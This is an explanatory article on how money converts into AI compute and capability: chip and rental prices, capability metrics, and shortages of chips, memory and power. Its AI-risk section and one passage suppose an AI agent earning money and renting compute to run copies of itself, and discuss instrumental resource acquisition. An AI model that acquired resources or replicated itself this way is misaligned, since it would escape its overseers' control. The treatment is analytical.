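# Exchange rates among money, compute and AI capability

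## What is being exchanged, and what does an exchange rate mean here?

AI companies spend money on computing power ("compute"), use it to build and run models, and earn money by selling what the models can do (their "capability"). An exchange rate between two of these resources is the amount of one that someone gets for a given amount of the other, such as hours of chip time per dollar or dollars of revenue per improvement in a model.

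Exchanges among money, compute and AI capability only partly resemble currency exchange. Buying or renting chips is an ordinary purchase. Turning compute into capability is a production process that also takes researchers, data and some luck. A company that sells capability still has it afterwards, because the same model can serve many customers.

### Money and compute

Figures for money in this industry come in three forms. A price is what a buyer pays for one unit, such as an hour of a chip's time. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres. A run rate is recent revenue or spending scaled up to a full year, so a company that takes in $1 billion in July has a run rate of $12 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue run rate at more than $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a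 year earlier. The paper adds that OpenAI's figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's, because when a customer buys through a cloud platform, OpenAI books only its own cut and Anthropic books the full amount.

Dollars spent are also a poor measure of compute obtained, since prices change. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, split growth in research spending into growth in prices and growth in quantities. They know of no ready-made price index for this, because compute prices fall quickly while researchers' wages do not.

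The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. Analysts use it to measure the total work in a training run. Sellers rent compute by the GPU-hour, the use of one AI chip for one hour. Converting between the two requires the chip's peak speed and the share of it that a program achieves. Nvidia's H100, long the standard AI chip, has a peak rating of roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. At 40 percent of that peak, one GPU-hour is about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. Newer chips do more, so analysts describe a mixed fleet in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it. Many data-centre announcements use gigawatts, which measure the electrical power a site can draw. Gigawatts indicate a site's size better than its computation, because newer chips do more work per watt.

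It also matters what the compute is for. Training compute produces a model, experimental compute goes to research runs that do not directly produce a released model, and inference compute runs the finished model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments took the rest, with similar ratios for Chinese companies. By that estimate, pricing a model by its final training run leaves out about 90 percent of the research compute behind it.

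Developers use inference compute to serve paying customers and, increasingly, for their own research. In a July 2026 launch post that Cunningham and colleagues quote, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Laboratories have not made public how much of their research budgets goes to this use.

### Capability has no natural unit

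Capability has no standard unit comparable to the FLOP for compute. The simplest measure is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. In its data, GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023, scored 92 percent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 1 percent on a set of mock competition problems in mathematics. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 87 percent on the competition problems, while the most any model could improve on GPT-4's GSM8K score was eight points.

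The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many benchmarks, 41 of them on Epoch AI's current overview, into a single score per model. The underlying statistical model gives each AI model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and then predicts

expected score of m on b = σ(α × (C − D)),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, the fit can place easy and hard benchmarks on one scale, and with them models years apart.

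Epoch AI fixed that scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It describes absolute values as meaningless by themselves, but differences between scores are meaningful, and a step from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. "Ten percent more ECI" is meaningless because the zero point is arbitrary, as it is in degrees Celsius. The index also shares the weaknesses of the tests it combines. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and a highly specialised model can score low overall while being very good at its speciality.

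A time horizon measures an AI agent's capability in human working time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, defines it on its regularly updated page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed with a stated reliability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and compared those times with the models' success. OpenAI's o3 had a 50 percent horizon of around 110 minutes.

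The choice of success rate matters a great deal. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, gives the horizon at any success rate p as

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

where h is the 50 percent horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take a model with a 50 percent horizon of eight hours. If β is 1, its 80 percent horizon is two hours, and if β is 0.5 it is thirty minutes.

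An eight-hour horizon refers to the human labour that the model can replace, not to how long it can work alone, as METR (2026) explains in a note on the measure's limitations. The same note gives error bars of about a factor of two in each direction, and reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a computer screen than for software tasks. The trend also depends on the tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task pool in January 2026, its estimate of the horizon's doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

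More recent work raises further doubts about what the horizon measures. In METR's update of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse where the work called for judgment. When models were asked to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that benchmark horizons badly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He cites usage data from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80 percent success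 rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Both sets of results can be true, because METR's core tasks have answers that a program can check and most paid work does not. A longer horizon therefore need not bring a proportionate gain in useful output.

Cunningham and colleagues include this gap in their model by separating "narrow" capability, which helps to improve AI algorithms, from "broad" capability, which raises economic output. An AI model could gain a lot of one and little of the other, and a single score would not show the difference.

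### Rate, volume, delay and loss

A quoted exchange rate usually holds for a small purchase, but every conversion has a volume beyond which the rate worsens. A researcher can rent eight chips this afternoon at the list price, while a company that wants a million has to wait for factories and power lines to be built, and its order may push up the price.

An exchange also has a delay. A customer who buys capability through an API, the interface to a model that runs on the provider's computers, gets an answer within seconds or minutes. A company that builds its own data centre and trains its own model may wait years, while its chips age and its loans accrue interest.

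The last property is how much is lost when someone reverses the conversion. Owners of chips can resell them or rent them out, normally for less than they paid. Nobody can turn a trained model back into the chip-hours used to train it. Its owner can only sell the model's services and buy new compute with the proceeds, which may be far more than the original cost, or nothing if the model is a failure.

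### Average and marginal rates, and elasticity

The average rate is total output divided by total input, and the marginal rate is what the last unit of input adds. Suppose a company's annual revenue, in millions of dollars, is 20 times the square root of its annual compute bill:

| Compute bill | Revenue | Average return per dollar | Marginal return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $200 million | $2.00 | $1.00 |
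| $400 million | $400 million | $1.00 | $0.50 |

At $400 million the company still covers its compute bill, but every dollar it spent after the first $100 million brought in less than a dollar. An investor who looks only at the average return may miss this.

Economists prefer to describe such a relation by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. The elasticity of Y with respect to X is ∂ log Y / ∂ log X, which equals the marginal rate divided by the average rate. For this company it is 0.5 in both rows of the table, so one percent more compute brings about half a percent more revenue. A power function Y = X^a has a constant elasticity of a. Real elasticities can change, and they tend to fall when some other input runs short.

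Elasticities along a chain multiply. If one percent more money buys 0.9 percent more compute, and one percent more compute yields 0.5 percent more revenue, then one percent more money yields 0.45 percent more revenue. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying elasticities in this way.

A percentage change in the ECI score is meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary. They therefore define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI score, so that a given gain in points always equals the same percentage gain in capability. They take the elasticity of capability with respect to training compute to be about 6.5, which means that one percent more compute adds roughly 0.065 ECI points. The 6.5 depends partly on the choice of scale. If Epoch AI had placed GPT-5 forty points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of twenty, the same facts would give 13.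 But the elasticity of whatever capability produces with respect to capability would then halve. The product of the elasticities around the loop would not change, so the loop can have a meaningful strength even though capability has no natural unit.

Elasticities are hard to observe directly, but they can be estimated from a company's accounts. If a company minimises its costs, and doubling all inputs doubles output, then the share of its budget spent on each input equals the elasticity of output with respect to that input. Otherwise, the company could produce more for the same money by moving spending from one input to another. If the company misjudges how much its inputs contribute to output, the equality fails, and its spending reflects only what its managers believe about those inputs.

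### One loop at three scales

Together, the conversions form a loop. As You and Bye describe it, better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes better AI. What counts as output and which prices stay fixed depend on who is converting.

For one firm, the output is its own revenue or, more loosely, whatever budget it can raise from customers and investors. A single firm can often buy more chips without raising their price much. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that the loop already operates at this scale.

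For the whole economy, the output is gross domestic product. Sales that one AI company takes from another add nothing to it, and chip prices can't stay fixed when everybody wants more chips at once. So the loop can be strong for a firm but weak for the economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

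The smallest case is a single AI agent, a model set up to pursue a task over many steps, that earns its own money and rents its own compute. Its earnings would be measured in dollars per day and its compute in GPU-hours, both far too small to shift any market price. The agent could sustain this loop of earning money and renting compute without becoming more capable, since it could spend its earnings on running more copies of itself.

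### Why writers on AI risk care about convertibility

Omohundro (2008), in "The Basic AI Drives", argued that goal-seeking systems of almost any design will tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently. The transcript of his conference talk, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, lists space, time, free energy and matter as resources that help with almost any goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses the term instrumental convergence for the general idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. He includes resource acquisition because advanced technology could turn basic resources to almost any purpose. On this argument, a machine built only to win at chess has a use for compute, and for money because money buys compute. The more easily resources convert into one another, the less it matters which of them an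 agent holds. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, criticises the thesis, using decision theory to test it on an agent with randomly selected desires. Gallow found biases towards leaving less to chance and towards preserving those desires, but no better than even odds that the agent would choose to gather resources. Bostrom himself makes the conclusion depend on how easily resources can be converted, since an agent that cannot easily acquire them or put them to use may not find it worthwhile to gather more.

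## How much compute does a dollar buy?

How much compute a dollar buys depends on whether the buyer purchases or rents chips, and the two rates have recently moved in opposite directions. A dollar spent on buying chips bought more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, but renting a given chip model cost more in autumn 2026 than a year earlier.

### Buying chips

Epoch AI estimates how much performance buyers of AI chips got for their money in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter it computes

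performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip i × units of i sold) / Σ (price of chip i × units of i sold),

where the sums run over 24 models of chip. Performance is the peak number of operations per second on the specification sheet, multiplied by the number of bits in the number format, so a chip gets no extra credit for doing twice as many operations at half the precision. Prices are in constant 2025 dollars and cover the chip alone, without the server around it. A chip that few people buy hardly affects the result, however good a bargain it is.

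On this measure, a dollar bought about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. The fitted growth rate is 49 percent a year (90 percent interval 36 to 66 percent), so the amount a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years.

Growth was far from 49 percent in most quarters. Until mid-2024, compute per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year, because most of the money went on H100s, whose price fell slowly, from about $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Then Nvidia's Blackwell generation arrived, and compute per dollar roughly doubled in a year. The first big Blackwell product, the GB200, gives 1.76 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, and its successor, the GB300, gives 2.33 times. By the last quarter of 2025, these two products accounted for almost four-fifths of the spending in the data.

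Google's and Amazon's own chips look far cheaper still. Google's TPU v6e provides 5.9 times as much compute per dollar as Nvidia's H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 provides 4.4 times as much. Much of that advantage comes from how Epoch AI has to price the chips. It uses the sale price for Nvidia's chips, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin. Google and Amazon mostly did not sell theirs, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. Google does save this money, but a customer who rents a TPU from Google also pays Google's margin, which the series leaves out.

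Older data show slower progress. In an earlier study of 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years and release prices every 5.03 years, which together imply that performance per dollar doubled roughly every two years. They also found that the speed at which chips can fetch data from memory doubled only about every 3.3 years. Work limited by memory speed, as running a large model often is, therefore gains less from a new chip than its peak rating suggests.

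The 49 percent is a weak basis for a forecast. It comes from twelve quarters that include one big change of generation, and the same fit made in mid-2024 would have shown almost no growth. The data also end just before January 2026, when server makers raised their prices steeply as memory became more expensive. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and data-centre industry, describes this episode.

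### What a gigawatt costs

Chips need servers, networks, buildings and power. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that, as of May 2026, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, and that servers make up 60 percent of the total cost of ownership.

To add the two sums, Epoch AI spreads the up-front cost over the life of each asset and includes the cost of the capital tied up in it. The yearly cost is then 24 percent of the purchase price for the servers and 13 percent for the building. The total is about $8.5 billion a year. Electricity accounts for only about $0.6 billion of that, using Epoch AI's inputs of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, 71 percent utilisation and a 14 percent overhead for cooling and the like. The total depends much more on how long the servers stay useful. It is $13 billion a year if they last three years and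 $7 billion if they last seven.

Nvidia's figure is higher. In October 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a gigawatt "costs about $50 billion" (quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, *Adding It Up*, 2026). Newer servers probably account for most of the difference, since Epoch AI's model assumes GB200 machines. Foxconn, which assembles servers for Nvidia, estimates up to $47 billion for a gigawatt of Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell (reported in Wccftech, *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*). The 3,557 racks in that estimate cost about $9.1 million each, or $32 billion in total, leaving about $15 billion for everything else.

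Estimates also differ in whether they count server power or total facility power. In its database of large sites, Epoch AI gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which includes electricity for cooling and other overheads. A reader who compares two announcements without checking which measure each one uses can be wrong by almost half.

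### Renting

SemiAnalysis divides the rental market into three segments. The first covers on-demand and spot capacity, and contracts of less than three months. Providers set a fixed on-demand price and usually leave it alone, so when demand rises, their chips get fully rented before the price jumps. The second segment covers contracts of three months to about three years, which smaller AI companies and other businesses mostly use. The one-year price in this segment reacts soonest to a shortage. AI laboratories dominate the third segment, four- and five-year "offtakes", in which one customer rents a whole cluster of 50 megawatts or more. Neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, like these deals partly because they can borrow against them.

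Most of the money spent on compute goes through negotiated contracts that aren't published, while most published prices are for on-demand capacity. According to the price history on SemiAnalysis' page, which also carries its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the on-demand price of an H100 stayed between $2.20 and $3.00 an hour from October 2025 to January 2026. The one-year contract price was rising over those months, so anyone who watched only the on-demand price would have thought the market was calm. In February there was nothing left to rent.

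In October 2026, reported prices for renting an H100 ranged from under $3 to nearly $7 an hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an index of neocloud transactions at $2.74 and a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised offers. Nebius, a large neocloud, raised its on-demand rate from $3.85 to $4.50 that month, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Amazon's on-demand rate was $6.88, according to IntuitionLabs' comparison of list prices.

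The best public series for contract prices is SemiAnalysis' price for renting an H100 for one year, which is based on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers and checked against transactions. SemiAnalysis also sells fuller versions of this data and helps to arrange rentals, so it has a financial interest in the market. The price fell from about $3 an hour in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026. For April 2026, the latest month available, SemiAnalysis gave a range of $2.10 to $2.70, with a midpoint of $2.40.

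After April the public evidence is patchier. H100 rents rose 35 percent between January and October 2026 according to Ornn, a start-up that tracks compute prices, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. A Russian report of the same data, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives 54 percent. Its figures range from 9 to 143 percent across chips, but Asianet Newsable gives that range for a comparison between actual rents and those that steady depreciation would predict. The Russian report may have confused the two comparisons, so the 35 percent looks safer. It also puts Ornn's H100 price about 23 percent below its January level at one point in the first quarter, just when SemiAnalysis found one-year contract prices rising fast. Either the rents Ornn tracks and one-year contract prices diverged for some weeks, or one of the indices is poor.

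Prices fell in November. The rent for Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, dropped from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19, compared with $4.55 a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. New American export rules had left Asian data centres with capacity that they could no longer expect to rent to Chinese firms. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* reports that one executive told The Information that multi-year rents on some of the most advanced chips had fallen by 30 to 40 percent in a few weeks. Another buyer in the same account got three- to five-year terms at up to 20 percent below October's average. These are individual deals in an opaque market, but they make it unsafe to assume that October's prices still hold.

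### The price of commitment

Renters who commit for years pay much less per hour. Cape Fear Advisors compared Huang's claim that a gigawatt can bring in $40 billion a year with data-centre companies' disclosures, and found that only contracts of three to six months bring in that much. The last column below converts the payments into hourly prices, using SemiAnalysis' rule of thumb that 50 megawatts run about 24,000 GB300 chips.

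| Commitment | Payment per megawatt per year | Approximate price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months | about $40 million | $9.50 |
| Three years | over $20 million | over $4.75 |
| Five years | $9.7–18.7 million | $2.30–4.45 |
| Ownership (Epoch AI's cost model) | $8.5 million | $2.00 |

The conversion is rough, since the contracts cover various chips and do not all count megawatts the same way. Still, renters with the cheapest five-year contracts pay little more than Epoch AI's estimate of the owner's cost, while renters who can leave after a few months pay more than four times that estimate. Most of the difference is what short-term renters pay to avoid the risk that the chips will be worth little in year four. Some of it may be because rents rose after the cheapest long contracts were signed.

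Silicon Data (2026), another price tracker, reported in April that long contracts were not meaningfully cheaper than on-demand rental and sometimes cost more, because buyers valued guaranteed capacity over savings. Its data reach only 36 months ahead and predate most of the year's rise in short-term prices, which may explain the disagreement.

Futures contracts let oil buyers fix a future price without storing oil, but no regulated American exchange offers them for compute yet. The exchange operators CME and ICE both plan compute futures, but neither had regulatory approval in November 2026, as Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports, and CME had missed its planned October start. It is unclear whether an hour on one provider's H100 is similar enough to an hour on another's to count as the same good. Another difficulty is that compute, like electricity, cannot be stored. Semafor's *The future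 of AI is an AI futures market* makes this comparison and adds that chips lose value as new ones come out.

### Why an old chip can get more expensive

SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier. Until late 2025, most people in the industry had expected H100 rental prices to fall as Blackwell chips spread, because Blackwell does the same work for less money.

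Renters should pay no more for an old chip than a new one would cost them for the same work. Nvidia rates a GB200 at about 2.5 times the speed of an H100, so if anyone can rent a GB200 for $4 an hour, nobody should pay more than $1.60 for an H100. If demand then outruns supply and the GB200's rent rises to $8, the ceiling for the H100 doubles to $3.20, even though the H100 hasn't changed and the GB200 costs its owner no more than before. Because the ceiling is a fraction of the new chip's rent, both rents can rise together as long as new chips are short. SemiAnalysis adds that H100s remain the best value for some training work, so in those cases the ceiling is higher than the ratio of peak speeds would suggest.

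Epoch AI's series measures what manufacturers charge for performance, while rent depends on what the next customer will pay for an hour of it. When rents rise faster than chip prices, the benefit of better chips goes first to those who already own chips. Renters of B300s got about 40 percent less compute per dollar at the end of October 2026 than a year before. Owners gained from the higher rents, and also because an H100 that still earns money in its sixth year spreads its purchase price over more years.

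The same reasoning makes old chips a risky investment. Once enough new chips arrive, the ceiling comes down for every older model at once.

### From dollars to FLOP

At 40 percent utilisation, an H100 performs 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. If that hour costs $2.35, a dollar buys about 6 × 10^17 FLOP, and a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 350 million GPU-hours and costs about $0.8 billion. The same run would have cost $0.6 billion at October 2025's price of $1.70 an hour, and would cost almost $1.6 billion at Nebius' on-demand rate of $4.50.

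An owner can get three times as much compute per dollar as a renter. At the table's $2.00 per chip-hour and the same 40 percent utilisation, a GB200 gives about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, and the run costs less than $0.3 billion. But the owner has to keep the chips busy for years to get that rate, and an idle month costs nearly as much as a working one.

Several things are missing from the $0.8 billion:

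- The run is the last step of a longer project. If final training runs take about a tenth of research compute, as in the estimate for OpenAI in 2024, the research behind this model costs nearer $8 billion at the same prices. Anthropic alone spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, though that sum also pays for serving customers.
- Researchers' salaries and training data are extra.
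- Hardware fails, and runs sometimes have to restart from a saved copy. The 40 percent allows for a program that uses the chip imperfectly but not for hours when the chip does nothing.
- Training at 8-bit instead of 16-bit precision can almost double the operations per hour, which would make the estimate too high.
- The $2.35 is the price of a one-year contract, usually with a quarter of the money paid in advance. A company that needs the chips for three months must find work for them in the other nine.
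- A run that finishes in 90 days needs about 160,000 H100s at once. In March 2026 SemiAnalysis had trouble finding 64, and half the providers it asked had none at all.

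## Why can more money fail to buy more compute?

A company that offers more money can usually get more chips. But if there are no spare chips, it gets ones that another buyer would have had, and the world has no more compute than before. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which sellers increase the quantity they supply when the price rises by one percent.

For compute, this elasticity depends on how long buyers can wait. Within a month it is close to zero, because nobody can build a data centre in a month. Over five years it may be large. Suppose all buyers together spend more and the elasticity of supply is s. Spending is price times quantity, and quantity grows in proportion to price^s, so

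quantity ∝ spending^(s/(1 + s)).

If total spending doubles, the results are:

| Elasticity of supply | Compute obtained | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | × 2.00 |
| 1 | × 1.41 | × 1.41 |
| 4 | × 1.74 | × 1.15 |
| 9 | × 1.87 | × 1.07 |

The formula holds for the market as a whole. A small buyer who doubles its own budget hardly moves the price and gets almost twice the compute.

### The sold-out market of early 2026

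The rental market of early 2026 came close to the case in the table's first row. SemiAnalysis found that by March, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. A new customer could wait half a year or outbid someone else, but could not make new chips arrive much sooner.

Price only partly determined who got the chips. Neoclouds could choose customers who would sign for longer, and some AI companies agreed to pay more than 20 percent in advance on contracts of over four years. Prepayments that large had been unusual for such contracts. Some of the biggest neoclouds also stopped renting out single servers. These terms favoured companies with cash in hand over those that could afford the same hourly rate but not the deposit.

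High prices also drew little capacity from those who already had it. Customers with on-demand chips kept them, presumably because they doubted they would get them back. Some H100 customers renewed their contracts through 2028, and AI laboratories renewed whole clusters, so few chips returned to the market, although some renters sublet parts of their clusters. On Amazon's spot market, customers competed for B200s, a Blackwell chip, at $14 an hour.

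### From wafer to server

An AI chip needs a logic die to do the arithmetic, stacks of fast memory, and a package that joins them. The finished chip then needs a server and electricity. More of one of these is useless without the others, so extra money raises output only if it increases the supply of whichever is scarcest. Some delay is unavoidable even when every factory has spare capacity. Epoch AI estimates that factories make the logic die about 16 weeks before the chip ships and package it about 8 weeks before.

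TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12 percent of that production in 2025, which left them room to outbid makers of phones and computers for more of it. They have less room now. TSMC usually stops adding capacity to a manufacturing process once it reaches its target, but in October 2026 it announced another plant for its 3-nanometre process because demand had exceeded its expectations, as NOWnews' *台積電法說會／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026) reports. Production there should start in the first half of 2028, at least fourteen months after the announcement. Another new 3-nanometre plant is due a year earlier, and in the meantime TSMC is converting some 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production.

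TSMC benefits when investors expect its chips to stay scarce, but it loses money if it builds too much. It has budgeted $60 billion to $64 billion for capital expenditure in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that analysts expect about $75 billion in 2027. Spending on that scale is better evidence of demand than a chief executive's remarks. A new competitor would take about as long to start production as a new TSMC plant. Elon Musk is aiming for volume production at his proposed Terafab in the second half of 2028, but he calls the schedule very uncertain, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

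High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips, is now the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that it made up 63 percent of component costs in the last quarter of 2025, up from 52 percent in early 2024. The 2025 share could be anywhere from 54 to 73 percent if the estimates for memory and for the other parts err in opposite directions. Spending on components rose by about $30 billion between 2024 and 2025, and HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of that.

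A large share of the cost does not prove a shortage, and the strongest claims of a shortage come from a seller. SK hynix (2026), a Korean memory maker, expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. It told investors that its HBM and its DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, are "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). That includes volumes still under negotiation, and signed contracts cover only somewhat more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. SK hynix also says that customers ask for more than twice what it can supply, according to 董's *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (2026). But customers who expect to get half of what they order have a reason to order double. The company had an operating margin of 80 percent in the third quarter, and its share price depends on investors believing that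 the shortage will last.

SK hynix's revenue rose by 32 percent in one quarter while DRAM prices rose by a percentage in the high twenties, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026). Leaving currency effects aside, most of the extra money went into higher prices, and volume grew by only a few percent. Supply jumps when a plant ordered long before is ready. SK hynix forecasts about 25 percent more DRAM volume for the fourth quarter, when its M15X plant is due to reach full capacity.

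Fear of a glut also limits how fast memory makers expand. SK hynix is bringing forward construction of its factory shells but will open the clean rooms in stages and install equipment as demand requires, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* (권 and 박, 2026). The company also warns that adding factories does not increase memory output proportionately, because HBM takes more manufacturing resources and finer processes add less output than they used to. Some customers, reportedly including Nvidia, are responding by moving from stacks of twelve memory chips to stacks of eight, which spreads scarce memory over more processors.

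The capacity of TSMC's CoWoS packaging process, which joins logic and memory on one base, grew from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, according to the industry estimates that Epoch AI uses. TSMC says it still cannot meet demand. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and HBM were the main bottlenecks in 2025, because the four big chip designers used more than 90 percent of both. But few other products need either, so AI's share would be high even in a glut. Because other buyers use so little, AI companies can gain hardly any supply by outbidding them, and additional packaging and HBM must come from new capacity.

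Servers were hard to get in early 2026 mainly because of the ordinary memory inside them. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common kinds were heading for four to five times their level of a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, which led some data-centre operators to postpone or abandon projects, so supply fell short of plans just as demand rose sharply. New Blackwell systems ordered in March took until June or July to arrive. SemiAnalysis helps arrange rentals, so it sees such shortages closely but also has a reason to stress them.

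### Power and the queue for it

Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. A finished one-gigawatt data centre without power would cost its owner more than $600 million a month on Epoch AI's cost model, so owners have a strong reason to secure electricity before ordering chips.

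Queues for grid connections make the shortage look worse than it is. In Texas, requests from large users exceed 470 gigawatts, and regulators suspect that much of this is speculative, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. At $38 billion a gigawatt, data centres on that scale would cost about $18 trillion. A place in the queue is cheap because the state asks for a financial commitment of $50,000 per megawatt, about 0.13 percent of the cost of building the data centre.

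According to Utility Dive, the Texas utility Oncor told analysts that 44 gigawatts of projects in its territory had met the stricter criteria for the first group of connection studies. Even those projects would cost about $1.7 trillion if they were all data centres. Oncor has an incentive to report a large figure, since utilities earn money by building power lines.

### Does each tenfold increase in scale add a year?

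Epoch AI's essay argues that every tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year between planning a project and deploying the resulting model. Its estimates are:

| Investment in compute | Main source of delay | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About six months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
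| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

A straight line through the midpoints rises by about a year per tenfold increase, or about ten months without the last row, the new chip factory. The essay is inconsistent, since it closes by saying that the increase might be "4 months instead of 8 months". Individual projects also vary more than the table suggests. Musk's company xAI completed Colossus, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion will take four to five years by the essay's estimate.

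Longer lead times do not have to slow growth by much. The essay starts from OpenAI's compute, which was then worth about $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, a 67-fold increase. If lead times grow by one year for every tenfold increase, they would be 1.8 years longer by then, and the trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2032. The essay forecasts 2035 because it adds up the delays at each stage, arguing that investors will wait to see what one stage earns before they pay for the next. Its forecast depends on investors' caution at least as much as on construction times. Companies that order the next data centre before the last one opens lose much less time, and the five-year memory contracts suggest that many now plan this way.

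The predicted slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. Epoch AI finds that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Some of that growth reflects higher prices, but the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Buyers can still run short if demand grows faster than supply. These figures do not yet test the essay's claim about $300 billion investments, because no laboratory has reached that scale.

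### Permits and export controls

Buyers can't remove some limits by offering more money. On 3 August 2026 Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, ordered the state's grid operator, ERCOT, to verify data-centre projects before advancing any more of them towards a connection. ERCOT announced the same day, in its *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026), that it would miss its 7 August deadline for classifying the projects in "Batch Zero", the first group of large connection requests that it studies together.

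On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to halt permits for data centres (Mondaq, *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting*, 2026). Developers could otherwise have avoided the first order by generating power on site with gas, which requires an air permit. The agency resumed permitting in mid-November, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, two weeks after Abbott lost his bid for re-election.

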